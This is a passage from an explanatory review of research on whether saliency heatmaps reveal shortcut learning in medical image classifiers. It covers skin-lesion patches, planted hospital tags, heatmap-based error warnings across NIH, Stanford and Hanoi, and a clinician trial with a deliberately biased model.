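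Coloured patches in skin images are a promising target for this method because they are large and vivid, and a network that uses them should produce many heatmaps with high values on the patch instead of the mole. But if the patches appear in different parts of the frame, their heatmaps may differ too much to form one cluster. Shrinking the maps would help with small shifts in position but not with patches on opposite sides of the image.

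The class a heatmap explains also matters, because coloured patches are associated with benign moles. A patch would lower the melanoma score, so a Grad-CAM map for melanoma could leave the patch dark. A map for the benign class would be more likely to highlight it.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* says that SpRAy can identify all of a model's distinct strategies if the user knows the subject well enough. That seems too optimistic for skin images. A dermatologist could immediately recognise a cluster of images with coloured patches, but might see nothing unusual in a cluster of images from one camera. The heatmaps may not form such a cluster if the cue is spread across the whole image.

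Patches can also be found by eye, and Bissoto and colleagues found enough of them this way to include them among their seven artifacts. But clustering heatmaps can show which of the many visible artifacts a particular network seems to use, and how often.

### Pasting patches onto melanomas

Nauta and colleagues tested whether a classifier relied on the patches. Pewton and colleagues report that the team trained a standard network, VGG16, on ISIC images in which only benign lesions had coloured patches. The team then pasted patches into images that had none, and removed existing patches by filling the area with artificial skin.

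When the researchers pasted coloured patches into images of malignant lesions, the network misdiagnosed significantly more of them. This showed that the network partly based its benign predictions on the patches, and it is stronger evidence of that reliance than a cluster of heatmaps.

Coloured patches are a more dangerous shortcut than ink because a patch beside a melanoma could cause a classifier to call the melanoma benign, and the patient might go untreated. Ink caused Moleanalyzer-Pro to flag benign moles, which could lead to unnecessary biopsies.

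A test on another collection could easily miss this risk. The Atlas images contain no coloured patches, so a test on them can't show what happens when a patch appears beside a melanoma. A test on a collection with patches only beside benign moles couldn't show this either.

Nauta and colleagues also proposed replacing the patches in the training images with artificial skin and retraining the network. This removes the cue before the network can learn it, but someone has to find the patches first.

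### Heatmaps after removing dark corners

Heatmaps can become more reassuring without diagnosis becoming more accurate. In an earlier study that Pewton and colleagues summarise, Pewton and Yap found that large dark corners biased networks towards melanoma. They developed a way to remove the corners and fill in the missing area. Afterwards, the heatmaps focused much more on the lesions, but accuracy was about the same.

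The dark corners may have affected too few diagnoses to change the overall accuracy, the artificial skin may have introduced new errors, or the heatmaps may have exaggerated the effect of the corners in the original images. Whatever the reason, a developer who judged the repair only by the heatmaps would have overestimated its effect on accuracy.

Pewton and colleagues later took the opposite approach and added dark corners to the training images. They started with 6,126 images without dark corners, half of melanomas and half of other lesions, and tested the networks on 4,124 images with real dark corners. Networks trained with artificial corners did better, particularly at recognising lesions that were not melanomas. The team concluded that these networks had learned to ignore the corners instead of treating them as a sign of melanoma.

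## Planted artifacts: can a heatmap reveal a known shortcut?

Nobody knew how much the skin networks had relied on dark corners, so it was hard to judge whether their heatmaps were right. Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by planting an artifact in the training images of a class they choose, then confirming that the trained network relies on it. They then know what a correct heatmap should show.

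### A hospital tag in hand X-rays

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted three artifacts: a hospital tag with the letters MGH, a pattern of vertical stripes, and a blurred background. They used knee X-rays, photographs of dogs, and hand X-rays, which the networks sorted into five age groups. In the hand X-rays, they paired the artifact with the pre-puberty group.

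The team then checked that each network relied on its artifact. They took images that lacked the artifact and that the network had placed in another group, added the artifact, and counted how often the network switched to pre-puberty:

spurious score = P(prediction with artifact = pre-puberty | prediction without artifact ≠ pre-puberty)

A network counted as "spurious" if this score was above 0.85, and as "normal" if the score was below 0.1 for all three artifacts and every group. The score comes from editing images, so the team knew which networks relied on an artifact before drawing any heatmaps. Anyone who suspects a particular tag and can paste it into X-rays could test for it the same way, without a heatmap.

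The team tested four kinds of heatmap: plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps of 50 noisy copies of an image. They compared maps using structural similarity, a measure of how alike two images look. Identical images score 1, and they treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

| Measure | Maps compared | Good result |
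|---|---|---|
| Detection | Spurious network on tagged images, against an ideal map that highlights only the tag | High |
| False alarm | Normal network on tagged images, against the same ideal map | Low |
| Cause for concern | Spurious network against normal network, both on untagged images | Low |

These are the results for the tag in hand X-rays:

| Heatmap | Detection | False alarm | Cause for concern |
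|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when the X-ray contained it and the network relied on it. They did much worse with the blurred background, where detection was 0.13 to 0.21. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that heatmaps can confirm reliance on a visible artifact that someone already suspects. This works only if the image contains the artifact and the map explains the class that the artifact accompanies.

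### Tags that the network ignores

The false-alarm column weakens even this conclusion. Adding the tag moved fewer than 10% of the normal network's predictions into any one group, yet its heatmaps still moderately resembled a map of the tag alone. With plain gradients, the similarity was 0.65 for the network that relied on the tag and 0.56 for the normal network. In the dog photographs, the normal network had the higher similarity, at 0.76 compared with 0.71. So a bright tag on such a heatmap is weak evidence that the network uses it.

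The similarity values are hard to interpret. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, applied the same measures to artificial heatmaps of simple shapes. A perfect map had a detection score of 1.000, but random noise scored 0.965. A moderate or high value alone therefore doesn't show that a heatmap detects the shortcut, and comparing spurious and normal networks is more informative.

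Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, made that comparison on a larger scale with 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. They trained one group of networks on photographs in which a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of dogs and 20% of cats. For a second group, the watermark appeared on half the photographs of each animal, so it gave no information about which animal was shown. A third group was trained on photographs without the watermark.

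The first group relied on the watermark. Its AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer predicted the animal. But the heatmaps barely differed between this group and the second. In all three groups, pixels in the watermarked area received about twice the average importance when the watermark was present, and about the average when it was absent.

Across five heatmap methods, the presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this measure. When the team compared the first two groups, whether the network had learned to use the watermark explained at most 3%. The maps also resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which uses no trained network.

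The team then reversed how brightness was coded, so that bright pixels had low values. The pictures looked the same and the networks performed about as well, but two of the methods now gave the watermark less importance than the same area in images without it. One was Gradient SHAP, a close relative of the Expected Gradients method in the COVID-19 audit. Its maps evidently depended heavily on the numerical pixel values.

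This is a serious problem for metal markers, which are usually bright and sharp-edged, although Clark and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM or medical images. The COVID-19 audit is also a small counterexample, since its heatmaps correctly did not highlight two markers that hardly affected the scores. Heatmaps can therefore be right about individual markers, even if their average behaviour makes it hard to trust a highlight on a bright marker.

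### Searching for an unknown shortcut

Adebayo and colleagues were mainly interested in a harder task. An engineer receives a network without knowing that it relies on a hospital tag, and may have no test images that contain the tag. Without such images, a heatmap can't highlight the tag, so the engineer would have to notice something odd about the heatmaps of ordinary images.

The cause-for-concern measure simulates this situation. With guided backpropagation, the spurious and normal networks produced very similar maps of untagged hand X-rays (a similarity of 0.75), so an engineer would probably notice nothing. The team drew the same conclusion for the other three methods, but those maps did differ, with similarities of 0.35 to 0.39, which are weak by the team's own standard. The measure doesn't establish that the tag caused the difference, since two sound networks can also produce different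 maps. An engineer with only one network would also have no second set of maps for comparison.

Cardozo and colleagues tested whether such differences contain useful information. For each planted artifact, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained a classifier to tell the two kinds apart from their heatmaps, using 70 networks of each kind, and tested it on the other 30 of each, where guessing would be right half the time.

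With Integrated Gradients, the classifier was right for 72% to 83% of maps in one collection of simple shapes and 99% to 100% in another. In the second collection, it was almost as accurate on images that had no artifact and came from classes the artifact had never accompanied. People could see no obvious sign of the shortcut in those maps. Extracting this information from the maps required dozens of networks already known to be spurious or normal, which a hospital checking one product wouldn't have.

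Adebayo and colleagues also tested what people could do with explanations. They asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned only some participants about possible artifacts.

| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
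|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The table gives median ratings. Heatmaps made people slightly more cautious about the spurious model, but their median rating stayed at the middle of the scale even after a warning. Only people who received both a warning and concept scores clearly rejected it.

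The concept scores came from a method called TCAV. The user collects images that share a feature, such as a hospital tag, and the method finds the direction in the network's internal features that separates them from other images. It then measures whether moving in that direction raises the score for a class. TCAV detected the tag and stripes without the false alarms of the heatmaps, but the user had to think to test for them. Scores for anatomy, such as the finger joints and wrist, did not reveal that a network relied on the tag.

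Software can suggest concepts by dividing images into segments. When Adebayo and colleagues tried this, it isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and blur.

Heatmaps can still help reveal an unsuspected cue, despite these results. DeGrave and colleagues noticed the position of the shoulders in COVID-19 X-rays partly because heatmaps highlighted it. But they were already looking for shortcuts, and the shoulders were present in the images they examined, so their setting was much more favourable than that of the dog-breed participants.

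### Which methods found the cue in chest X-rays

The choice of heatmap matters even when the cue is present. In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) planted three artifacts in CheXpert images: a hospital tag in the lower left corner, bright vertical lines, and a slanted obstruction across the bottom. They trained networks on these images to detect an enlarged heart. Each artifact appeared in 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the positive training images and never in the negative ones.

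The artifact appeared in the same proportion of test images as training images, so AUC rose as the artifact became more common, reaching almost 1 when every positive image had it.

Sun and colleagues scored each heatmap by how much of the artifact it highlighted:

confounder sensitivity = artifact pixels in the top 10% of the map / all artifact pixels

If a tag covers 400 pixels and 300 of them are among the map's top 10%, the score is 0.75. A random map would average 0.10. The team also compared each image's map with and without the artifact, since the two maps should differ if the artifact changes the diagnosis. They used only images where adding the artifact changed the predicted class, up to 100 per test.

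SHAP did best among the five methods that explain an existing network. It was extremely good at finding tags but had difficulty finding the bright lines. The team suggested this was because a small tag often fits within one of the patches SHAP evaluates, while a thin line crosses many. The gradient-based methods, Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, performed poorly. LIME and a method that generates altered versions of the X-ray also did less well than SHAP.

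Attri-Net had the best overall balance and was the only method that showed the bright lines in a way people could easily understand. It is a classifier that generates a map for each disease, then makes its diagnosis from those maps with a simple statistical formula. A developer could choose it for a new product, but couldn't use it to explain a ResNet-50 that a hospital already uses.

Guided backpropagation highlighted the artifact about equally whether or not the training images had contained it. Sun and colleagues treated this as a failure, because a network trained without artifacts shouldn't rely on them. But they kept only images for which the network's diagnosis changed when they added the artifact. Even a network trained without artifacts was responding to the artifact in those images, so the highlighting may have been correct.

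The study supports using SHAP to check for a visible tag that someone already suspects. It doesn't test whether a person would find an unknown tag, because the scoring required the tag's exact location and every scored case included the tag. Sun and colleagues said studies with human users would be the ultimate test.

### Moving the heatmap onto the anatomy

If a heatmap highlights the shoulders instead of the lungs, an obvious remedy is to train the network until the map highlights the lungs. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) tested whether this also makes the network more reliable. They had expected better maps to come with better performance.

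One experiment used X-rays from NIH and PadChest to train networks to detect an enlarged heart. In training, 90% of the positive images came from PadChest and 10% from NIH, and in testing these proportions were reversed. This is harsher than an ordinary cross-site test because the networks have already seen images from both hospitals, but the hospital now points to the wrong diagnosis. A second experiment reversed the link between pneumonia and the direction of the X-ray beam between training and testing.

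The researchers used masks to define where the networks should look. For the heart images, a circular mask excluded the edges, and for pneumonia, experts had drawn boxes around the abnormal areas. They tried five ways to discourage the networks from using anything outside the mask:

- *Scrambling* shuffles the pixels outside the mask during training.
- *ActDiff* penalises differences between the network's internal features for the original and scrambled images.
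- *Adversarial training* pushes the network to produce features from which a second network can't tell the original and scrambled images apart.
- *GradMask* and *RRR* directly penalise gradients outside the mask.

To score a map, the team selected its highest-valued pixels, matching the number of pixels in the mask. They then divided the area shared by the selection and the mask by the total area the two covered, so perfect agreement gives 1. The table shows averages over ten runs, with overlap measured on Integrated Gradients maps.

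| Training method | AUC, hospital link reversed | Overlap | AUC, beam link reversed | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Scrambling | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

In the hospital experiment, ActDiff and GradMask substantially shifted the regions that the maps highlighted and slightly improved the AUC. The network trained with scrambling had the highest AUC, although its maps highlighted the shoulders even more than those of the ordinary network. Someone who judged the networks by their maps would have rejected it.

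Removing the link between hospital and diagnosis from the training data helped classification far more than correcting the map did. An ordinary network that the team trained on unlinked data had an AUC of 0.93, although its overlap was only 0.42. ActDiff, trained on the linked data, had a higher overlap of 0.58 but an AUC of only 0.73.

The beam experiment shows the same mismatch for ActDiff, which raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68 while its overlap fell. But all the overlaps are very low. If a box covered a tenth of the image, randomly chosen pixels would give an overlap of about 0.05, so differences between 0.02 and 0.08 may mean little. Grad-CAM also often misses the abnormality itself, as Chapagai and colleagues found in a comparison with radiologists.

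A likely reason for the mismatch is that the shortcut can also be inside the mask. Differences between hospitals in contrast or sharpness affect the heart and lungs too, so a network can keep using them after its heatmap has moved onto those organs. When Viviano and colleagues tried the same methods on artificial images in which the only shortcut was a small box in a corner, the maps and performance did improve together.

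A poor heatmap therefore doesn't establish why a network fails elsewhere, and the problem can remain even when the heatmap looks good. Viviano and colleagues cautioned that they had used small datasets and extreme differences between training and test images. Results varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.09 for scrambling in the hospital experiment.

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, found a similar pattern with pictures of clothing on varied backgrounds. They planted coloured squares, informative backgrounds and colour casts as shortcuts. Training methods that directly constrained the heatmap increased the share of importance on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy without the shortcut rose by at most 1.6 points. Training on images of the clothing alone raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. This helped least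 with the colour casts, because isolating the clothing doesn't remove a tint that covers the whole image.

### Comparing the heatmaps of three networks

Some recent methods make heatmaps more useful by combining them across a dataset. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) introduced OSCAR, which compares three networks: the disease network under investigation, a network that predicts the suspected shortcut (such as the patient's sex), and a baseline trained to detect the same disease on data in which the disease and the shortcut are unrelated.

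OSCAR divides every heatmap into the same regions and ranks them from most to least important. It then takes each region's median rank over all test images, which gives one ranking for each network. If the disease network relies on sex, its ranking should resemble that of the sex network more closely than the baseline can explain. The method measures this with a partial correlation:

r(D,S given B) = [r(D,S) − r(D,B) r(S,B)] / √[(1 − r(D,B)²)(1 − r(S,B)²)]

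D, S and B are the rankings of the disease, shortcut and baseline networks, and r is the ordinary correlation between two rankings. Suppose the disease and sex networks have a correlation of 0.80. If their correlations with the baseline are 0.50 and 0.40, the partial correlation is 0.76. If their correlations with the baseline are instead 0.90 and 0.88, the partial correlation is only 0.04, because nearly all the similarity is shared with the baseline.

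The baseline could reduce the false alarms that Clark and colleagues found. If a metal marker has high heatmap values in every network simply because it is bright, that pattern should also appear in the baseline and largely cancel out.

Achara and colleagues tested the method on CheXpert images with and without pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. They created the shortcut by selecting images, not by adding a visible artifact. In the 10,000 training images they chose, almost every woman had an effusion and almost every man did not, with 25 exceptions of each kind. Using Grad-CAM, they found partial correlations of 0.76 to 0.92, depending on the network design and how they divided the image. Across all their tests, which also included brain MRI scans and photographs of faces, the values ranged from 0.76 to 0.97.

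The values fell towards zero for the chest X-rays as the team added more exceptions and weakened the shortcut, but sex remained easy to decode from the disease network's features. For one design, the decoding AUC was 0.924 with the strongest shortcut and 0.909 in the balanced baseline. OSCAR was therefore tracking something closer to how much the network relied on sex than to whether sex could be decoded, although a correlation between maps is less direct evidence than changing the cue.

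OSCAR can also map how much each region contributes to the partial correlation. For chest X-rays, the contributions were spread over much of the image, perhaps because breast tissue casts a broad shadow. Using the map to reduce the influence of suspect regions had little effect. ResNet-50's accuracy in its worst group, defined by sex and diagnosis, rose from 25.9% to 30.3%, while another network's fell from 34.6% to 33.4%. On photographs of faces, where the shortcut was easier to locate, the same correction raised ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy from 20.8% to 74.8%.

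OSCAR requires considerable prior knowledge, although nobody has to mark the shortcut's location. The user must name the suspected attribute, have a label for it for every training image, and collect enough cases to train a balanced baseline. The images also need to be roughly aligned. OSCAR can't be used on many of the early COVID-19 datasets because their worst-case confounding makes a balanced baseline impossible.

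*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) relies less on fixed positions. It combines heatmaps with segmentation maps of the objects in each image and summarises the results in tables. In tests with planted shortcuts, the tables revealed cues that appeared in only a small fraction of images and barely affected accuracy. The method serves much the same purpose as clustering heatmaps, but the segmentation has to separate the cue from its surroundings.

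### Real hospital markers

Adebayo and colleagues' advice about choosing images and classes applies directly to real markers. A new hospital may use a different marker, so heatmaps drawn only on its X-rays might never show the marker the network learned. An auditor should also examine images from the training hospitals.

The choice of class is just as important, because a Grad-CAM map for pneumonia could hide a token that lowered the score.

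False alarms are probably also a risk with metal markers. Adebayo and colleagues found false alarms with tags in real hand and knee X-rays, and metal markers are bright and have sharp edges, features that received high heatmap values in Clark and colleagues' photographs.

The success rates for detecting planted tags are less likely to carry over to real markers. A planted tag looks the same each time and appears beside only one class in training. Real laterality markers appear in most chest X-rays, whatever the diagnosis, so a network has to learn differences in their shape or position. Real markers are also usually less strongly linked to disease. And because the marker is only one of many clues to the hospital, a heatmap could highlight it and still fail to show most of the hospital's influence on the diagnosis.

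The user study may underestimate what specialists can do, because radiologists know what belongs in an X-ray and many developers now know that markers can be shortcuts. But once someone suspects a marker, swapping it between X-rays tests this more directly than drawing another heatmap. *RoentMod* (2025), which introduces a model for editing chest X-rays, supports editing on practical grounds, noting that experts have to review large sets of heatmaps by hand to identify shortcuts. However, image generators can add features that nobody requested, so a changed diagnosis might not be caused by the marker.

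## Heatmaps as error warnings at new hospitals

Developers also offer heatmaps as a safeguard for individual patients, reasoning that a doctor who sees a bright patch in an implausible place will distrust the prediction. This could help at a new hospital even if nobody has identified a shortcut, because the doctor only needs to know that the prediction is probably wrong. It works only if the maps look plausible when the model is right and implausible when it is wrong.

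### Locating disease on chest X-rays

Early tests checked whether heatmaps fall on the disease. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) compared eight heatmap methods on two public collections, one with outlines of each pneumothorax and one with boxes around areas of pneumonia. The study scored each map on precision, the share of highlighted pixels inside the marked area, and recall, the share of the marked area that is highlighted. The area under the precision-recall curve combines the two over every brightness cut-off, and a perfect score is 1.

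As a low baseline, the team averaged all the outlines from the training and validation images and used this single map for every patient. The high baseline came from networks trained specifically to locate the disease.

| Map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst heatmap method | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Same average map for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best heatmap method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
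| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

XRAI, which highlights whole regions instead of single pixels, was the only method that beat the average map at locating disease, but it was too insensitive to what the network had learned. The team tested this by replacing the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, and checking whether the map became as different from the original as a map of another X-ray. XRAI's maps did not change enough on either collection. Grad-CAM passed this test on both collections but did not beat the average map on either.

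A heatmap can score badly for locating disease because it misrepresents what the network uses, or because the network really does use something outside the outlined disease. Arun and colleagues give the example of a chest tube, much of which may lie outside the outlined pneumothorax. A heatmap that correctly showed that the network was using the tube as a shortcut would score lower as a result.

In 2022 Adriel Saporta, Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and colleagues tested seven heatmap methods on ten conditions, according to Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*. Ridley reported in *Solving the 'black box'* that all seven consistently did worse than radiologists. Grad-CAM was the best of them, according to *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*.

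### A test at NIH, Stanford and Hanoi

In November 2026, Chapagai and colleagues tested whether heatmaps can be used to tell right predictions from wrong ones, which neither comparison above did. They used X-rays from the training hospital and from hospitals in two countries. They trained two networks, DenseNet-121 and ViT-B/16, on NIH images. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and learns how to combine information from them.

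For each decision, a network judged whether one X-ray showed one finding, such as an enlarged heart. The researchers called a positive decision a flag. They had labels for 12 findings at NIH and Hanoi and eight at Stanford, which gave 303,768 decisions per network. Radiologists had agreed on the labels for the Stanford and Hanoi images, while software had extracted the NIH labels from reports.

| Source | X-rays | Decisions per network | DenseNet-121 flags | Wrong flags |
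|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 21,834 | 262,008 | 19,862 | 64% |
| Stanford | 720 | 5,760 | 480 | 47% |
| Two Hanoi hospitals | 3,000 | 36,000 | 1,160 | 57% |

With around half the flags wrong, a reliable warning would have been very useful.

The team first checked whether the brightest point of each Grad-CAM map fell inside the finding. For 520 findings at Stanford that other radiologists had also marked, the brightest point fell inside 57.5% of the time with DenseNet-121 and 38.1% with the transformer, compared with 88.8% for the radiologists' own points.

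How well the heatmaps located an abnormality depended heavily on its type. The brightest point of DenseNet-121's heatmap was inside 96.4% of the boxes for an enlarged heart at NIH, but only 5.3% of those for thickening of the lung's lining at Hanoi. The heart is a large target near the middle of the image, so a hit there is weaker evidence of precise localisation.

### Anatomical enrichment

A doctor checking a heatmap might reasonably ignore small errors of position and ask only whether the map falls on the chest. Chapagai and colleagues turned this check into a number called anatomical enrichment:

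E = (attribution inside the chest / total attribution) / (area of the chest / area of the image)

Attribution here means the positive values of the heatmap. The chest region is the area inside an outline that software draws around the lungs and heart on each X-ray, with a small margin. It contains almost all of the area that radiologists had marked as abnormal.

If the chest covers half the image and receives 80% of the attribution, enrichment is 0.80 / 0.50, or 1.6. A map that spreads its attribution evenly over the whole image has an enrichment of 1, however large the chest is. Dividing by the chest's share of the image makes hospitals comparable, since some frame the chest more tightly than others.

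A map dominated by a marker would have much lower enrichment. In the earlier four-cell class activation map example, the positive values were 8 in the cell with the metal marker and 1 and 3 in two others. If the three cells without the marker make up the chest, they cover 75% of the image and receive 4/12 of the attribution, so enrichment is 0.44.

DenseNet-121 rarely produced maps that fell mainly outside the chest. Its median enrichment was between 1.55 and 1.67 for both right and wrong flags at every site, and fewer than 3% of its flags had a value below 1. At Stanford, treating any value below 1 as a warning would have caught at most about 6% of the wrong flags, even if all the flags with warnings had been wrong.

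The network could still have used shortcuts. When the chest covers half the image, an enrichment of 1.6 leaves 20% of the attribution outside the chest, perhaps on a marker. Attribution to a drain inside the chest can also raise enrichment as much as attribution to the collapsed lung. The researchers did not plant a shortcut or record drains and markers, so their results show how well heatmaps detect errors in general, but not how many of those errors came from shortcuts.

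### Detecting wrong flags

To measure how well enrichment warns of errors, the team calculated the chance that a random correct flag had higher enrichment than a random incorrect one. This is an AUC for detecting errors instead of disease. For example, if two correct flags have enrichments of 1.9 and 1.5 and two incorrect ones have 1.7 and 1.4, the correct flag is higher in three of the four possible correct-incorrect pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

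They compared enrichment with the network's confidence. They measured confidence as a margin, the log odds of the predicted probability minus the log odds of the threshold for a flag, which can be calculated without a heatmap. With a threshold of 0.20, a probability of 0.25 has a margin of 0.29 and a probability of 0.50 has a margin of 1.39.

A useful heatmap would add information beyond this confidence. To test for this, the team fitted two formulas. The first combined the margin with a second measure of confidence, how closely the network's predictions agreed for an X-ray and its mirror image. The second also included enrichment. The team fitted both on half of the NIH test patients and then applied them unchanged to the other half and to the new hospitals, as a developer would after calibrating a warning system before selling it.

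| Network and site | AUC for errors, margin | AUC for errors, enrichment | Change from adding enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | +0.002 |
| DenseNet-121, Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | −0.009 |
| DenseNet-121, Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | −0.023 |
| Transformer, NIH | 0.660 | 0.524 | +0.000 |
| Transformer, Stanford | 0.656 | 0.536 | +0.005 |
| Transformer, Hanoi | 0.681 | 0.522 | +0.002 |

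At NIH, enrichment was close to useless for both networks. Adding it to confidence never produced a meaningful improvement, and the confidence intervals exclude a gain of more than 0.011 at any site. This rules out even a modest benefit from enrichment when a developer calibrates the system at the training hospital.

Confidence was a better warning than enrichment, but still not a good one. Keeping only the half of DenseNet-121's Hanoi flags with the largest margins reduced the share that were wrong from 56.6% to 42.1%. Keeping the half with the highest enrichment reduced it only to 50.3%. At NIH, choosing flags by enrichment was slightly worse than keeping them all.

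### Why the relation reversed

At Hanoi, enrichment gave some information about DenseNet-121's errors (AUC 0.618), but adding it to the warning system made the system worse. At NIH, flags with more attribution on the chest were slightly more likely to be wrong after accounting for confidence, so the formula assigned a higher risk of error when enrichment was high. At Hanoi, high enrichment instead indicated that a flag was more likely to be correct. The relationship changed in the same direction with LIME and SHAP maps, so a peculiarity of Grad-CAM can't explain the reversal.

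Much of it probably came from the mix of findings. At Hanoi, the median enrichment was 1.94 for an enlarged heart and 1.33 for infiltration, a hazy area in the lung. DenseNet-121 flagged infiltration in 195 Hanoi X-rays, but the radiologists had found it in only 58, so at least 137 of these low-enrichment flags were wrong. These errors make low enrichment look like a warning sign when all findings are pooled, even if it can't separate right from wrong flags for infiltration alone.

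When the team analysed each finding separately, the typical AUC for enrichment was 0.51 at NIH and 0.53 at Hanoi. Noisy labels could also have contributed to the difference between the hospitals. Some of the "wrong" flags at NIH are probably real abnormalities that the labelling software missed, and their heatmaps would look plausible because the flags were correct.

A hospital could try to avoid the reversal by refitting the formula on its own labelled X-rays. Refitting gave enrichment the right sign at Hanoi but did not significantly improve the detection of wrong flags. It helped more with missed findings, raising the AUC for errors by 0.030 and 0.052 for the two networks at Stanford and by 0.024 for DenseNet-121 at Hanoi. The maps of missed findings tended to be more concentrated on the chest than those of true negatives, perhaps because the network had detected some signs of disease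 but not enough to cross the threshold.

These gains came from an exploratory analysis, and they require labels from the new hospital. Chapagai and colleagues think a hospital would do better to use those labels to adjust its thresholds and confidence scores.

The negative result also applies to only one way of summarising a heatmap. Disagreement between heatmap methods might be a better warning of errors, and it was often large. On DenseNet-121's flags, enrichment values from LIME correlated at only 0.06 to 0.45 with those from Grad-CAM and SHAP.

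### Why the map is not a second opinion

For networks like DenseNet-121, a class activation map uses exactly the same evidence as the prediction. Averaging the feature maps and then weighting them gives the same result as weighting them first, so the map's average equals the class score S_c minus the constant b_c that the network adds at the end, called the bias. Over a grid of N cells, the map therefore adds up to:

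Σ_(u,v) M_c(u,v) = N(S_c − b_c)

In the four-cell example, the map's values were 8, 1, −2 and 3, which add up to 10 and average 2.5. If the network had a bias of −1, its score would be 2.5 − 1, or 1.5, and 4 × (1.5 + 1) is also 10. DenseNet-121's grid has 100 cells, so its map adds up to 100 times the difference between the score and the bias.

A doctor who treats a high score and a bright map as two separate reasons to believe a finding is counting the same evidence twice. If a chest drain raises the pneumothorax score, it must also raise the map's total. Grad-CAM's total can differ because the method drops negative cells, but it still uses the same feature maps and weights.

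The position of the evidence adds information that the total lacks, since a total of 10 could come from a marker or from a lung. Enrichment measures position, and for flags it was almost uncorrelated with the margin. It failed to improve error detection because position was only weakly related to whether the flag was right. For instance, a scar that resembled pneumonia could produce a false flag with a high score and a bright patch over the lung.

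The transformer does not end with an average over a grid, so the equation does not apply to it. Enrichment was no more useful for that network, whether the team used Grad-CAM, LIME or SHAP.

### One edema case in 121

The cross-site test revealed a serious problem that the heatmaps did not. DenseNet-121's sensitivity for edema, or fluid in the lungs, fell from 0.424 at NIH to 0.008 at Stanford, where it detected one of 121 cases and the transformer detected none. DenseNet-121's sensitivity for an enlarged heart also fell, from 0.409 to 0.136.

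DenseNet-121 could still rank patients reasonably well. Its AUC for edema at Stanford was 0.83, but almost all the X-rays with edema scored below the threshold chosen at NIH. Stanford could recover much of the lost sensitivity by lowering the threshold, but this would cause more false alarms.

Reporting only AUC would also have hidden this. DenseNet-121's average AUC fell only from 0.857 to 0.824 over the eight findings labelled at Stanford. It rose from 0.829 to 0.893 over ten findings at Hanoi, perhaps because the radiologists' labels there were cleaner than those at NIH.

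Heatmaps are badly suited to finding this fault because they are calculated without using the threshold. Lowering the threshold could turn a missed case into a detected one without changing the map. If a product shows heatmaps only for the patients it flags, a doctor would have no map for the other 120 patients.

The maps did differ between hospitals. At Stanford, DenseNet-121's attribution was less concentrated on the chest for five of the six findings with enough flags to compare, but the transformer's overall enrichment rose from 0.99 to 1.20. Such changes might help a hospital notice that its X-rays differ from the training images, but it would need labels to tell whether the predictions had become less reliable.

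### Clinicians and a biased model

Chapagai and colleagues did not test how doctors would use the maps. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan had tested how clinicians use such maps in a randomised trial, published in *JAMA* in 2023, with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Each clinician judged whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, after seeing their symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays.

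The Hospitalist reported that 226 clinicians received heatmaps with the model's predictions and 231 received predictions alone. Each clinician first assessed two patients without a model, then six with one. The model was systematically biased for three of those six, according to PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024).

The biased models were deliberately built to use shortcuts. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one that gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density.

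Without a model, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
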